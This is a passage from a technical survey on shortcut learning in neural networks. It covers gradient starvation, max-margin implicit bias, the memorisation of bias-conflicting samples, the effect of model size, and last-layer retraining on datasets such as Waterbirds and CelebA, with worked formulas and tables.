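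The network has one hidden layer of ReLU units, which output zero unless their weighted input is positive. Its weights start small, and both layers train together on log-loss. Each step uses a large batch of new samples, so the network cannot improve by memorising. Without the shortcut, such a network can learn XOR from $d$ times a power of $\log d$ samples, which is only slightly more than $d$.

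Training with the shortcut goes through three phases. In the table, $\eta$ is the learning rate, $\theta$ is the size of the starting weights, and the phase lengths leave out constant factors.

| Phase | Length in steps | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| Ia | $\frac{1}{\eta}\sqrt{\log d / d}$ | Each unit's shortcut weight takes the same sign as its output weight |
| Ib | $\frac{1}{\eta}\log\log d$ | The shortcut weights grow exponentially |
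| II | $\frac{1}{\eta}\left(\frac{\log d}{\log\log d} + \log\frac{1}{\theta}\right)$ | Shortcut growth slows, and growth of the XOR feature almost stops |

The first phase matters because a unit can help to predict the label from the shortcut only if its two weights have the same sign. A unit that starts with opposite signs first has to move its shortcut weight through zero. Once the signs agree, a larger weight in either layer increases the push on the other, which produces the exponential growth of phase Ib:

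$$\Delta w_{\text{shortcut}} \approx \eta\,(|w_{\text{shortcut}}| + \theta)$$

The XOR feature can also grow exponentially in this phase, but the constant term in its growth is smaller by a factor of about $\sqrt d$. The shortcut pushes every active unit in a consistent direction from the first step. XOR affects a unit's average update only through inputs for which $x_1$ and $x_2$ determine whether the unit is active. Such inputs are rare at first, because the noise in the other numbers usually determines whether a unit is active. By the end of phase Ib, the network predicts the label from the shortcut on almost every input. Nothing has suppressed the XOR feature yet, but it has grown much less than the shortcut.

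Suppression of the XOR feature begins in phase II, when the margins of nearly all aligned samples are close to a value $\bar\gamma$ and those of nearly all conflicting samples are close to $-\bar\gamma$. As $\bar\gamma$ rises, the gradient contributions of aligned samples shrink like $e^{-\bar\gamma}$, and the proof shows that the XOR feature's growth slows similarly. Conflicting samples still contribute large gradients, but the theorem assumes there are too few of them to compensate.

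LaBonte and Muthukumar prove that after about $\log(d)/\eta$ steps, with probability close to 1, accuracy is at least $1 - d^{-C}$ on aligned samples and at most $d^{-C}$ on conflicting ones, where $C$ is a constant. As the input length $d$ grows, accuracy tends to 1 on aligned samples and to 0 on conflicting ones. By this point, a similar network trained without the shortcut would have learned XOR. The theorem makes precise what Shah and colleagues saw in experiments, where networks did not use a feature that they could learn when it was the only one available.

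The most restrictive condition is that the conflicting share must shrink faster than $1/\log d$ as the inputs get longer. The reason is that the shortcut keeps growing only while $e^{-\bar\gamma}$ is larger than the conflicting share, and by the end of the proof $e^{-\bar\gamma}$ has fallen to about $1/\log d$. In effect, the theorem describes training before the shortcut reaches its ceiling. It doesn't cover a dataset with a fixed conflicting share that trains for long enough, and real datasets are of that kind. (The analysis of the first two phases doesn't need this condition.)

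The proof also requires a small learning rate, small starting weights, a sufficiently wide network and batches much larger than $d$. LaBonte and Muthukumar acknowledge that it depends on inputs of $+1$ and $-1$, a two-layer network, and one shortcut competing with one intended feature.

### When the intended feature can catch up

If the conflicting share stays fixed, the shortcut eventually stops growing. Its ceiling is a margin of

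$$\gamma^* = \ln\frac{q}{1-q}$$

which is also the best score for a model that uses only the shortcut. Above it, the conflicting samples push the shortcut weight back down. Because they also push the XOR feature up, the network may be able to learn XOR later.

LaBonte and Muthukumar simulated a network with ten hidden units and inputs of 100 numbers, where the intended feature was an XOR. When the share of bias-conflicting samples was large enough, several units began to learn the XOR feature around step 500. In similar runs, the network eventually classified both aligned and conflicting samples perfectly. It also kept the shortcut, mostly in separate units.

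They estimate how long this takes with a simplified model of a single unit. The shortcut starts at its ceiling, and the XOR feature starts with a small weight $w_0$. The total push on the XOR feature is $2q(1-q)$, made up equally of pushes from aligned and conflicting samples. This is the same sum as the 0.095 calculated above for 95%. The unit's squared output weight, which equals $\gamma^*$, multiplies this push, so the XOR weight grows exponentially at the rate

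$$R = 2q(1-q)\,\gamma^*$$

It overtakes the shortcut weight, which equals $\sqrt{\gamma^*}$, at time

$$\tau^* = \frac{\ln(\sqrt{\gamma^*}/w_0)}{R}$$

From then on the unit classifies conflicting samples correctly. One unit of time is $1/\eta$ steps. For a starting weight of 0.01, and the learning rate of 0.05 from their simulations, the formula gives:

| Conflicting share | Time to overtake | Steps |
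|---|---|---|
| 10% | 12.6 | 253 |
| 5% | 18.4 | 368 |
| 1% | 59.0 | 1,180 |
| 0.5% | 103 | 2,065 |

The share of conflicting samples affects the wait much more than the starting weight, which appears only inside a logarithm. Reducing the share from 10% to 1% makes the wait almost five times as long, whereas reducing the starting weight from 0.01 to 0.001 at a 1% share makes it only about 43% longer.

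These figures are rough because the formula leaves out the time the shortcut needs to reach its ceiling and the effect of a growing XOR feature on the margins. LaBonte and Muthukumar argue that ignoring the effect on the margins changes the time to overtake by no more than a constant for a given conflicting share, but they have no proof for a whole network, where units affect one another. The formula also fails when the correlation is weak. It gives a longer time for a conflicting share of 40% than for 10%, and at 50% the growth rate $R$ is zero, although a network learns XOR easily when there is no correlation. The formula fails here because the simplified unit gets its output weight entirely from the shortcut.

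When the share of conflicting samples is fixed and new samples keep arriving, starvation therefore appears to delay learning of the intended feature but not prevent it. This matches the experiments in *Complexity Matters* that used fresh samples at every step, where networks eventually learned the intended feature even when 99% of samples were aligned.

A fixed training set can end this process early. Wang, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *Navigate Beyond Shortcuts*, trained a network for 500 epochs on Corrupted CIFAR-10 with 5% conflicting samples. Its accuracy on aligned images rose quickly for about the first 60 epochs. The network then began to fit the conflicting training images and brought their loss to zero, but its accuracy on new conflicting images stayed low. Once the loss is zero, even the conflicting samples contribute no gradient, so training no longer improves how well the network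 learns the intended feature.

Wang and colleagues also measured how tightly the network's internal representations of images from the same class clustered. On unbiased data, the clusters kept tightening until the end of training. On biased data, they tightened while the network was learning the shortcut and then stopped. Wang and colleagues attribute this to both the scarcity of conflicting samples and the stability of the representations the network had already formed around the shortcut. Their measurements fit this explanation but can't separate the two causes. Starvation also doesn't explain how the network managed to fit the conflicting images without learning much about the objects in them.

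### Large clusters and squared error

The results so far depend on losses such as log-loss, under which samples contribute less to the gradient as their margins grow. Lim and colleagues show that the share of aligned samples also affects what a network learns under squared error. In a very wide network trained with this loss, the error along each direction of the neural tangent kernel shrinks at its own rate, independently of the others. Learning one direction therefore does not slow the learning of another, but some directions are still learned much faster.

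They model the data as a mixture of clusters and the network as linear. The rates then depend on how many samples each cluster contains and where its centre lies. Their formulas can be applied to the four points of Nagarajan and colleagues, with each point now the centre of a cluster with variance $\sigma^2$ in every direction. The kernel has two main directions:

| Direction | Eigenvalue | Value at $q = 0.95$, no spread |
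|---|---|---|
| Sum of the two features | $2q + \sigma^2$ | 1.9 |
| Difference between the two features | $2(1-q) + \sigma^2$ | 0.1 |

The network learns the sum 19 times as fast as the difference. A model that has learned only the sum gives both features equal weight, so it does well on aligned samples, but its average output for conflicting samples is zero. It also needs the difference to classify conflicting samples correctly. If the clusters have no spread, the network eventually learns the difference and gives the shortcut no weight.

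If the clusters have some spread, the imbalance remains after training. Lim and colleagues give a simple formula for clusters whose centres $\mu_k$ are at right angles to each other. When $\pi_k$ is a cluster's share of the data and $S$ is the average variance within clusters, the size of the final weight along the direction of cluster $k$ is

$$|w_k| = \frac{\pi_k\|\mu_k\|}{S + \pi_k\|\mu_k\|^2}$$

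If the centres have length 1 and the average variance is 0.1, a cluster with 47.5% of the data gets a weight of 0.83, and one with 2.5% gets 0.20. With no variance, both would get a weight of 1 regardless of size. Lim and colleagues found the same pattern in a small nonlinear network, whose decision boundary tilted towards the larger clusters only when the clusters were spread out.

The assumption that clusters lie at right angles doesn't fit most biased data. A waterbird on land shares its bird with one aligned group and its background with the other, so its cluster cannot be at right angles to both. The general formula doesn't need this assumption. For the four overlapping clusters, with $q = 0.95$ and a variance of 0.1, it gives weights of 0.725 on the intended feature and 0.225 on the shortcut. These weights match those in the earlier ridge regression example because variance within clusters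 enters the formula exactly as a penalty on large weights does.

This result about the final weights has less to do with gradients than the result about speed does. Spread within a cluster makes the intended feature noisy, so the shortcut helps predict the label. The formula describes the linear predictor with the lowest squared error, which any successful training method would reach. The result therefore supports the view that the shortcut is useful information at least as much as the view that an early lead becomes permanent.

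Both results assume a linear network, squared error and clusters that spread equally in all directions. The result about speed also assumes a very wide network, and the one about final weights assumes labels that nearly separate the clusters. Lim and colleagues restrict their conclusions to clusters whose centres have similar lengths, because a longer centre speeds up learning but can reduce the final weight. They also show mathematically that limiting the margins would not remove the preference for large clusters.

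Their finding that shortcuts in photographs are more available than the intended features comes from a pretrained ResNet-18 on Waterbirds and CelebA. However, they chose the shortcut labels by hand after looking at what the network predicted on test images. The comparison shows that the labels the network followed were easy for it to learn, but is weaker evidence that the kernel could have identified the shortcut in advance.

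## The view that using the shortcut and memorising the exceptions is the cheaper fit

Longer training can make up for the delay that gradient starvation causes in learning the intended feature, but not if the classifier that training eventually approaches also uses the shortcut. Gradient descent favours small weights, and a model can sometimes keep its weights smaller by using the shortcut for the aligned samples and memorising the conflicting ones. *Memorising* a sample means fitting it through its own noise, such as the exact pattern of leaves behind one pelican, which doesn't help the model classify new samples. This would explain how a model can classify every conflicting training sample correctly and still get most new conflicting samples wrong.

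### The classifier that training approaches

Training data are *linearly separable* if some linear classifier gets every sample right. Log-loss then has no minimum, because doubling the weights of such a classifier always lowers the loss further. The weights therefore keep growing, and only their direction matters for the predictions. Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues (2017), in *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data*, proved that this direction approaches that of the max-margin classifier:

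$$\hat w = \arg\min_w \|w\|^2 \quad \text{such that} \quad y_i\, w^\top x_i \ge 1 \ \text{ for every training sample } i$$

The preference for small weights arises because the samples with the smallest margins come to dominate the gradient, not because of any term in the loss. Under the exponential loss, a sample with a margin of 10 contributes about 7 times as much to the gradient as one with a margin of 12. Once the weights have doubled, the margins are 20 and 24, and the first sample contributes about 55 times as much. Eventually, only the samples closest to the boundary affect its direction. Training with a penalty on large weights leads to the same classifier if the penalty shrinks towards zero.

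The weights turn towards the max-margin direction very slowly. For almost all datasets, their distance from that direction shrinks like $1/\ln t$ with training time $t$, while the loss shrinks like $1/t$. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes late training as a period in which the weights grow and their direction slowly rotates. A model with a tiny training loss may therefore still be far from the max-margin direction.

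The max-margin classifier depends on which distinct samples the training set contains, not on how much weight each has in the loss. Giving a sample 19 times its usual weight has the same effect on the gradient as lowering its margin by $\ln 19$, or 2.9, which becomes negligible as margins grow. Copying the aligned samples does not change the limit of training either, although it does affect the path to that limit, through statistical skew.

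### Counting the exceptions

Sagawa and colleagues proposed the memorisation argument in 2020. It concerns *overparameterised* models, which have enough capacity to reach zero training error whatever features they use. Such a model could learn either the intended feature or the shortcut, then memorise the samples that feature gets wrong. Sagawa and colleagues suggest that training favours whichever option requires less memorisation.

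Suppose 50 of 1,000 training samples are conflicting. The intended feature equals the label, $+1$ or $-1$, plus normally distributed noise with a standard deviation of 1, so it has the wrong sign in about 16% of samples. The shortcut has almost no noise, so it is wrong only for the conflicting samples. A model that relies on the shortcut has to memorise 50 samples, while one that relies on the intended feature has to memorise about 159. With 200 conflicting samples, relying on the shortcut requires more memorisation, because it leaves 200 exceptions while the intended feature still leaves about 159.

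To connect this count to the size of the weights, they give each sample many extra inputs that contain only noise. With enough of these inputs, the noise in one sample is almost at right angles to the noise in any other, so a model can change its prediction for one sample alone by adding weight along that sample's noise. If the noise has squared length $\sigma^2$, raising the sample's margin by $c$ this way adds $c^2/\sigma^2$ to the squared size of the weights.

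One can work out this cost for the example. The cheapest way to rely on the shortcut at an aligned share of 95% is to give it a weight of about 0.9. Each aligned sample then falls 0.1 short of the required margin of 1, and each conflicting sample falls 1.9 short. The total cost is

$$\frac{950 \times 0.1^2 + 50 \times 1.9^2}{\sigma^2} = \frac{190}{\sigma^2}$$

The table compares this with the smallest-weight fit that relies on the intended feature. It leaves out the weights on the two features, which are small compared with the weights used for memorisation unless the noise vectors are very long.

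| Conflicting samples in 1,000 | Exceptions to the shortcut | Exceptions to the intended feature | Cost with the shortcut | Cost with the intended feature |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 50 | About 159 | $190/\sigma^2$ | About $462/\sigma^2$ |
| 200 | 200 | About 159 | $640/\sigma^2$ | About $462/\sigma^2$ |

The ordering of the two fits reverses here as it did with the counts, but at about 133 conflicting samples instead of 159. The number differs because samples with the right sign but too small a margin must also be fitted partly through their noise. Both comparisons leave out classifiers that combine the two features, although the max-margin classifier can combine them.

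### The theorem and its conditions

Sagawa and colleagues' proof covers such combinations. Let $\sigma_u$ and $\sigma_a$ be the noise levels of the intended feature and the shortcut, and $n_{\text{al}}$ and $n_{\text{con}}$ the numbers of aligned and conflicting samples. They prove that the max-margin classifier has a worst-group error of at least 2/3, with high probability, under these conditions:

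| Condition | What it requires |
|---|---|
| Aligned share at least $1 - \frac{1}{2001}$ | At least 2,000 aligned samples for every conflicting one |
| $n_{\text{con}} \ge 100$ | Together with the first condition, at least 200,000 aligned samples |
| $\sigma_u^2 \ge 1$ | The intended feature has the wrong sign in at least 16% of samples |
| $\sigma_a^2 \le \frac{1}{16\ln(100\,n_{\text{al}})}$ | The shortcut's noise level is at most about 0.06 |
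| $\sigma^2 \le n_{\text{al}}/600^2$ | The noise vectors are not too long, so memorising is not too cheap |
| Enough noise inputs | The model can memorise any sample |

An error of 2/3 is worse than guessing. A model without the noise inputs cannot memorise, and its worst-group error is provably below 1/4. The 1/4 bound assumes unlimited data, an aligned share of exactly 2000/2001, a noise level of 1 in the intended feature, and no noise in the shortcut.

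The theorem's conditions are much more extreme than those in any of the usual datasets. Its proof requires 2,000 aligned samples per conflicting one, whereas Waterbirds has 19. In the worked example, the shortcut is already the easier fit at 19 to one. The theorem shows that the failure can happen, but its thresholds are a poor guide to when it does.

The comparison between the two models also depends on the training method. The bound of 1/4 applies to *reweighted* training, which multiplies each sample's loss so that every group has the same total weight. The bound of 2/3 applies to both reweighted and standard training, because the weights in the loss don't affect the max-margin classifier. Standard training would do badly even without the noise inputs, because at this aligned share the best predictor for the training data follows the shortcut unless the intended feature is exceptionally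 strong. Such a predictor would misclassify about 99.7% of conflicting samples. The theorem therefore shows that overparameterisation removes the benefit of reweighting, but not that a larger model does worse than a smaller one under standard training.

### Model size under reweighted training

Sagawa and colleagues tested the effect of model size under reweighted training on two image datasets and one synthetic dataset. For CelebA, they trained a 10-layer ResNet and varied its width from 1 to 96. For Waterbirds, they passed the images through a fixed, pretrained ResNet-18 and trained a logistic regression on 1 to 10,000 random combinations of its outputs.

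| Dataset | Best small model | Its worst-group error, training | Its worst-group error, test | Worst-group test error of models with zero training error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA | Width 1 | 12.4% | 25.6% | Above 60% |
| Waterbirds | 90 random features | 17.7% | 26.6% | 42.4% at best |
| Synthetic | Underparameterised | Low | 28.5% | About 55% |

Average test error fell as the models grew, so someone who looked only at the average would have chosen the large ones. The small models show that the intended feature can be learned from these data. A large model could in principle learn it too and memorise the training samples that the small model gets wrong. But the large models do worse on the rare groups, which suggests that training leads them to a different solution, not that they lack capacity.

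The synthetic data allow a more direct test of this explanation. Of the 3,000 samples, 90% are aligned. The intended feature consists of 100 numbers, each equal to the label plus noise with a standard deviation of 10. Averaging the 100 numbers reduces the noise to a standard deviation of 1, as in the worked example, so even the best classifier using only the intended feature is wrong 16% of the time. The shortcut has the same form but a tenth of the noise.

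When Sagawa and colleagues replaced the shortcut with pure noise or made the four groups equal in size, larger models no longer had a higher worst-group error, and an overparameterised model did best. Making the shortcut noisier than the intended feature also removed the harm from size. These results match the memorisation argument, since each change removes the advantage of using the shortcut. Larger models had a higher worst-group error only when the aligned share was high and the shortcut was less noisy than the intended feature.

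The argument is less convincing for the image datasets. It works only if the intended feature gives the wrong label for many samples, and a bird's shape does so only to the extent that networks extract it imperfectly. The experiments don't measure how many exceptions a network would have to memorise with each feature.

### When the intended feature has no exceptions

Nagarajan and colleagues showed that a classifier can fit the data with smaller weights by using the shortcut and memorising the exceptions, even if the intended feature classifies every sample correctly, because fitting more samples requires larger weights. On their two-class digit task, they converted the images into a large number of random features so that a linear classifier could separate the classes, and found that the weights of the max-margin classifier grew with the number of training images. They don't prove that this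 must happen in general, but suspect that it happens because larger training sets contain more of the rare, difficult images.

Adding a sample cannot reduce the smallest possible weights, because it only adds a requirement. The weights grow when the new sample is harder to fit than the earlier ones. If its intended feature has a strength of 0.1, reaching a margin of 1 with that feature alone takes a weight of 10.

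Let $w_{\text{all}}$ be the smallest weights on the intended feature that fit all training samples, and $w_{\text{con}}$ the smallest that fit only the conflicting ones. Because there are few conflicting samples, $w_{\text{con}}$ is often much smaller. A model can use the shortcut to classify the aligned samples, and then needs the intended feature only to fit the conflicting ones. The gap between the two sizes is what they call geometric skew, and the ratio

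$$r = \frac{\|w_{\text{con}}\|}{\|w_{\text{all}}\|}$$

measures it, with a small ratio meaning a large skew.

A small example shows the saving. Suppose the hardest aligned sample has an intended feature of strength 0.1, the hardest conflicting sample has one of strength 1, and the shortcut always has strength 1. Using only the intended feature requires a weight of 10. Using both features, the classifier has to satisfy

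$$0.1\,w_u + w_a \ge 1 \qquad \text{and} \qquad w_u - w_a \ge 1$$

The smallest weights that do so are 1.82 on the intended feature and 0.82 on the shortcut, with a combined size of 2.0 instead of 10. This classifier fits the training data perfectly, but it misclassifies any new conflicting sample whose intended feature is weaker than 0.45, and some aligned training samples have features this weak. The classifier with a weight of 10 would classify all of these new samples correctly.

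Nagarajan and colleagues prove that, when the shortcut takes the values $+1$ and $-1$, its weight in the max-margin classifier satisfies

$$1 - 2\sqrt{r} \;\le\; w_a \;\le\; \frac{1}{r} - 1$$

This simplified version leaves out small correction terms. At $r = 0.01$, the shortcut's weight is at least 0.8, so reversing the shortcut lowers a sample's margin by at least 1.6, which is enough to misclassify a sample that had a margin of 1. At $r = 0.8$, the weight is at most 0.25, so reversing the shortcut lowers the margin by at most 0.5 and the prediction stays correct. The other bounds, an upper limit of 99 at $r = 0.01$ and a negative lower limit at $r = 0.8$, are uninformative.

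They acknowledge that the bounds are not tight. The steps of their proof support a tighter lower bound of about $1 - 2r$, which is 0.98 at $r = 0.01$. In the small example, where $r = 0.1$, the published bound guarantees a weight of only 0.37, while the steps of the proof guarantee 0.78, close to the true value of 0.82.

The result also explains why the max-margin classifier gave the shortcut no weight in the dataset with only four distinct points. The intended feature is equally strong in all four, so the conflicting samples are as hard to fit as the whole set. The ratio $r$ is therefore 1, which makes the upper limit on the shortcut's weight zero.

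The theorem assumes that the intended feature determines the label and keeps the same distribution after the shift, and that the shortcut's value doesn't depend on the intended feature within each class. The digits meet these assumptions, and the stronger the shortcut's correlation with the label in training, the less accurate the max-margin classifier was on data with the shortcut reversed. A ResNet that classified small photographs containing a coloured line failed similarly, with accuracy dropping by at least 10% when the link between colour and class changed. The researchers argue that the network also needs larger weights to fit more photographs, but the theorem does not cover the network.

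One of their examples has no visible correlation between the label and the shortcut. They tinted most photographs of cats and dogs blue and a few green, regardless of the animal, and then tested a ResNet on green images only. Its accuracy fell by at least 20%. They attribute the drop to a hidden correlation between the label and part of the difference between two colour channels. If they are right, sorting images by visible colour would not identify the aligned samples.

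### Fewer parameters than samples

In both arguments so far, the model had more parameters than it needed to fit the data. Puli and colleagues aimed to show that the preference for the shortcut can arise without this. In their data model, the label $y$ is $+1$ or $-1$ with equal probability, and the shortcut $z$ matches it with probability $\rho$. The input is

$$x = [\,B z,\; y,\; \delta\,]$$

where $B$ sets the scale of the shortcut, the second input is the label itself, and $\delta$ consists of $d-2$ independent noise values with variance 1. A linear model could classify everything perfectly by using the second input and ignoring the rest.

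Puli and colleagues generated data this way, with $d = 300$, $B = 10$ and $\rho = 0.9$, for the linear model mentioned earlier, which fitted all 1,000 training samples but failed when the correlation reversed. On test data, where only 10% of samples are aligned, the model was right on about 90% of aligned samples and 30% of conflicting ones, or 36% overall. Overall test accuracy was still below 50% after 50,000 epochs, when the training loss was about $10^{-9}$. The loss on conflicting training samples also approached zero, so the model must have fitted them through the noise inputs.

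Their theorem concerns the max-margin classifier for $n$ samples, of which $k$ are conflicting. It states that there are constants $C_1$ and $C_2$ such that, for large enough $n$, the conditions

$$k < \frac{n}{10}, \qquad d \ge C_1\, k \ln(3n), \qquad B > C_2\sqrt{d/k}$$

imply $B w_z > w_y$ with probability at least $1 - 1/(3n)$. The shortcut then contributes more to the output than the intended feature does. On a new conflicting sample the two contributions have opposite signs, and the noise is as likely to help as to harm, so accuracy on these samples is at most 50%.

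The proof constructs a classifier whose noise weights are the sum of the conflicting samples' noise vectors, each multiplied by its label. For a conflicting training sample, the sum includes its own noise, which raises its margin in proportion to $d$. For an aligned sample, the sum contains only unrelated noise, and the typical change grows only like $\sqrt{d}$. When $d$ is large enough, the classifier can therefore correct the conflicting samples without disturbing the aligned ones. The shortcut needs only a small weight because its scale is $B$, so a weight of $1/B$ changes the output by 1.

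A rough calculation shows how the trade-off depends on the number of conflicting samples. Let the shortcut contribute $s$ and the intended feature $1-s$ to an aligned sample's margin of 1. On a conflicting sample, the two features together contribute $1-2s$, so the noise has to supply the missing $2s$. If the noise vectors are nearly at right angles, the squared size of all the weights is

$$\frac{s^2}{B^2} + (1-s)^2 + \frac{4s^2k}{d}$$

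which is smallest at

$$s = \frac{1}{1 + 1/B^2 + 4k/d}$$

With $B = 10$, $d = 300$ and only 10 conflicting samples, $s$ is 0.87, so the shortcut dominates. With 100 conflicting samples, about as many as in the simulation, $s$ is 0.43 and the intended feature contributes more. The calculation leaves out the disturbance to the aligned samples, which makes memorising even less favourable.

This suggests that the theorem does not explain the accompanying simulation. With $n = 1{,}000$ and $k = 100$, $k\ln(3n)$ is about 800, so 300 inputs satisfy the second condition only if $C_1$ is below 0.37, and the first condition is at its limit. The model in the simulation may instead have been far from the max-margin classifier when training stopped, because convergence to it is logarithmic. The failure is real in either case, but the simulation is weaker evidence than the theorem that the end point of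 training causes it.

The theorem also covers models with fewer parameters than samples. If $d$ is a fixed fraction $\tau$ of $n$, the conditions on $k$ become

$$\frac{k}{n} < \min\left\{\frac{1}{10},\; \frac{\tau}{C_1\ln(3n)}\right\}$$

The conflicting share therefore has to shrink slowly as the dataset grows. Like LaBonte and Muthukumar's theorem about XOR, this result does not apply when the conflicting share stays fixed and the data is unlimited.

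In *The Pitfalls of Memorization*, Bayat, Pezeshki and colleagues (2024) trained a linear model on similar data, with and without noise inputs. The aligned share was 90%, and the shortcut had five times the scale of the intended feature. Without noise inputs, the model first learned the shortcut, then moved its boundary towards the intended feature to fit the conflicting samples, and finally classified new samples of both kinds correctly. With noise inputs, it memorised the conflicting samples and kept relying on the shortcut. The correlation and the relative scale of the features were the same in both cases, so the difference came from the opportunity to memorise.

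Bayat and colleagues compare using the shortcut and memorising the exceptions to Ptolemy's astronomy, which kept the Earth at the centre and added small extra orbits to explain why planets sometimes appeared to move backwards. They also link memorisation to gradient starvation, because memorised samples contribute almost no gradient for learning the intended feature.

### Whether overparameterisation is to blame

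The three accounts differ on whether overparameterisation is necessary. Sagawa and colleagues treat it as essential, because a model without spare capacity cannot memorise the exceptions. Nagarajan and colleagues call their results agnostic about it. Puli and colleagues argue that it is not necessary and object to both earlier accounts.

They object that the intended feature in Sagawa and colleagues' setting is noisy, so even the best predictor for the training data would use the shortcut. The setting therefore can't explain failures on perception tasks like CelebA. Against Nagarajan and colleagues, they argue that a positive weight on the shortcut need not cause any errors, and give an example where test accuracy is still 100%. The small example with weights of 1.82 and 0.82 illustrates this, since that classifier errs only on conflicting samples with a weak intended feature.

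Much of the disagreement arises because the noise inputs serve different purposes in the two datasets. In Sagawa and colleagues' data, both features have exceptions, so no classifier that uses only those two features can fit every sample. The model needs enough noise inputs to make the whole dataset separable. In Puli and colleagues' data, the intended feature already separates the classes, so the model needs only enough noise inputs to memorise the conflicting samples, and that number can be far smaller than the number of training samples. For this kind of task, the number of noise inputs relative to conflicting samples is therefore more informative than the number of parameters relative to all samples.

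Experiments on real networks don't support the simple claim that larger models are worse. In *The Effect of Model Size on Worst-Group Generalization*, Pham, Chan and colleagues (2021) varied the depth and width of several image networks and of BERT under standard training. They trained the models on Waterbirds, MultiNLI and two tasks based on CelebA until the models fitted nearly all the training data. Worst-group error never rose noticeably with size. It stayed about the same for networks that started from random weights, and fell on Waterbirds and MultiNLI for pretrained networks. On Waterbirds, a pretrained ResNet-152 had a worst-group error about 18% lower than that of a pretrained ResNet-18.

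These results are compatible with those of Sagawa and colleagues, who used reweighted training but also found a high worst-group error at every model size under standard training. A small model does not fit the conflicting samples, whereas a large one memorises them, and standard training does little to make either rely on the intended feature. Reweighting does more to make the small model rely on it but has little effect on the large one.

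The memorisation argument does not by itself predict that larger pretrained networks improve. They may improve because they extract the intended feature more cleanly. Using that feature would then leave fewer exceptions to memorise and need smaller weights, so training would favour it over the shortcut more often. Pham and colleagues suggest that pretraining matters but leave its effect on the worst group for future work.

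### From linear classifiers to deep networks

The proofs discussed so far concern linear classifiers. *Gradient Descent Maximizes the Margin of Homogeneous Neural Networks* (Lyu and Li, 2019) extends part of the max-margin result to homogeneous deep networks. A network is *homogeneous* if multiplying all its weights by a positive number $c$ multiplies its output by $c^L$, where $L$ is a fixed power. ReLU networks without bias terms (constants added within each layer) have this property, with $L$ equal to the number of layers.

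Because larger weights increase every margin, Lyu and Li study the smallest margin in the training set relative to the size of the weights:

$$\bar\gamma = \frac{\min_i\, y_i f_\theta(x_i)}{\|\theta\|^L}$$

They prove that, once the network has fitted all the training data, a smoothed version of this quantity never decreases. The direction of the weights approaches points that satisfy the first-order conditions for maximising $\bar\gamma$.

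This result is weaker than the linear one. Meeting the first-order conditions does not guarantee that $\bar\gamma$ is as large as it can be, so a deep network may not settle on the solution with the smallest weight norm for a given margin. The theorem also doesn't cover the order in which the network fits the samples, because it applies only after the network has fitted them all. For ReLU networks, the proof assumes infinitely small training steps.

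Convergence is slow here too. Lyu and Li trained a convolutional network on handwritten digits with a constant learning rate. After 10,000 epochs, $\bar\gamma$ had reached about $1.8 \times 10^{-4}$ and was still rising. With a learning rate that increased as the loss fell, it reached about $1.2 \times 10^{-3}$ in the same number of epochs. The networks in most experiments on biased data train for 300 epochs or fewer, so they probably stop far from any limit. *Position* (2026) therefore treats the preference for large margins in complex models as a prediction to test, by tracking the margins in a network's last hidden layer after the training error reaches zero.

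The choice of optimiser adds further uncertainty. Soudry and colleagues stress that their result is specific to gradient descent and that adaptive methods such as Adam, which many networks are trained with, lead to different solutions. Puli and colleagues, however, cite later work proving that Adam similarly tends towards large margins.

A more basic difficulty is that nobody knows how much weight each option takes in a deep network. In a linear model, one can calculate the weight needed to use a feature or memorise a sample. In a deep network, both amounts depend on the architecture and any pretraining. The weight needed to use a feature may also be closely related to how easy the feature is to learn, which would make this view similar to the one about easier features. Marty and colleagues' description-length theory has the same structure, but it replaces the weights on features with the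 bits needed to specify a model, and memorisation with the bits needed to correct the model's predictions.

*Uncovering Memorization Effect in the Presence of Spurious Correlations* (2025) provides some direct evidence that deep networks memorise conflicting samples, and traces this memorisation to a small portion of a network's neurons. Intervening on these neurons substantially lowered accuracy on the minority groups but hardly affected the majority groups. In the linear models, removing the noise weights would have much the same effect on training accuracy. The experiment doesn't show that the network memorised these samples because doing so took smaller weights than using the intended feature.

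A large network that memorises the exceptions can also still have learned something about the intended feature. In *Overparameterisation and Worst-Case Generalisation*, Menon, Rawat and Kumar (2021) found that overparameterised networks can do better on both the average and the worst group after a correction at the end of training. They either retrained only the final classification layer or moved the threshold for choosing a class. Neither correction changes the features in the earlier layers, so those layers must already have contained information that the original classifier did not use well.

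## Whether the intended feature is missing or present but outweighed

The competing explanations differ on what a failing network has learned. If networks ignore every feature but the simplest, or if the shortcut permanently suppresses the intended feature, a network trained on Waterbirds never learns to recognise the birds. Under the other explanations, it can learn both birds and backgrounds but give the background too much weight in the final decision.

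A classifier's structure lets researchers test whether the intended feature is missing or outweighed. The layers before the final one turn an image into a list of numbers, called the *representation*, which has 2,048 entries in a ResNet-50. For each class, the final layer multiplies these numbers by weights and adds up the results to get a score. The problem is in the representation if the feature is missing, and in the final layer if it is outweighed. Researchers can replace the final layer without changing the rest.

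### Refitting the final layer

Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022), in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, replaced the final layer as follows:

1. Train a network in the standard way on the biased data.
2. Discard its final layer and freeze all the others.
3. Take held-out images with known groups. Keep all of the smallest group and draw equally many at random from each of the others. For Waterbirds this gives 133 images per group, or 532 in total.
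4. Pass these images through the frozen layers and fit a new linear classifier to their representations.
5. Measure worst-group accuracy on the test set.

With two classes, step 4 solves

$$\min_w \; \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m} \log\left(1+e^{-y_i\, w^\top h(x_i)}\right) + \lambda\|w\|_1$$

where $h(x)$ is the frozen representation and $m$ the number of balanced images. The penalty sets many weights to exactly zero, so the classifier can drop irrelevant features. Kirichenko and colleagues repeated the fit on ten random balanced subsets and averaged the weights. The background carries no information about the bird in these images, so if the representation held nothing else, the new classifier could only guess.

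The experiments used four datasets. The new one, CivilComments, consists of online comments labeled toxic or non-toxic, and the shortcut is whether a comment mentions an identity such as a religion or race.

| Dataset | Worst group, original | Worst group, refitted | Average, original | Average, refitted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 74.9% | 92.9% | 98.1% | 94.2% |
| CelebA | 46.9% | 88.3% | 95.3% | 91.3% |
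| MultiNLI | 65.9% | 74.7% | 82.8% | 82.1% |
| CivilComments | 55.6% | 70.1% | 92.1% | 87.2% |

The averages use the training-set proportions, so they fall when the classifier stops using a shortcut that is usually right.

The balanced images alone could not have taught a network much about birds. When Kirichenko and colleagues retrained every layer from scratch on those images, worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds was 35.6%. But on CelebA it was 77.8%, which shows that a few hundred portraits can teach a network a good deal about hair colour. The 88.3% for CelebA is therefore weaker evidence about what the network learned from the biased training.

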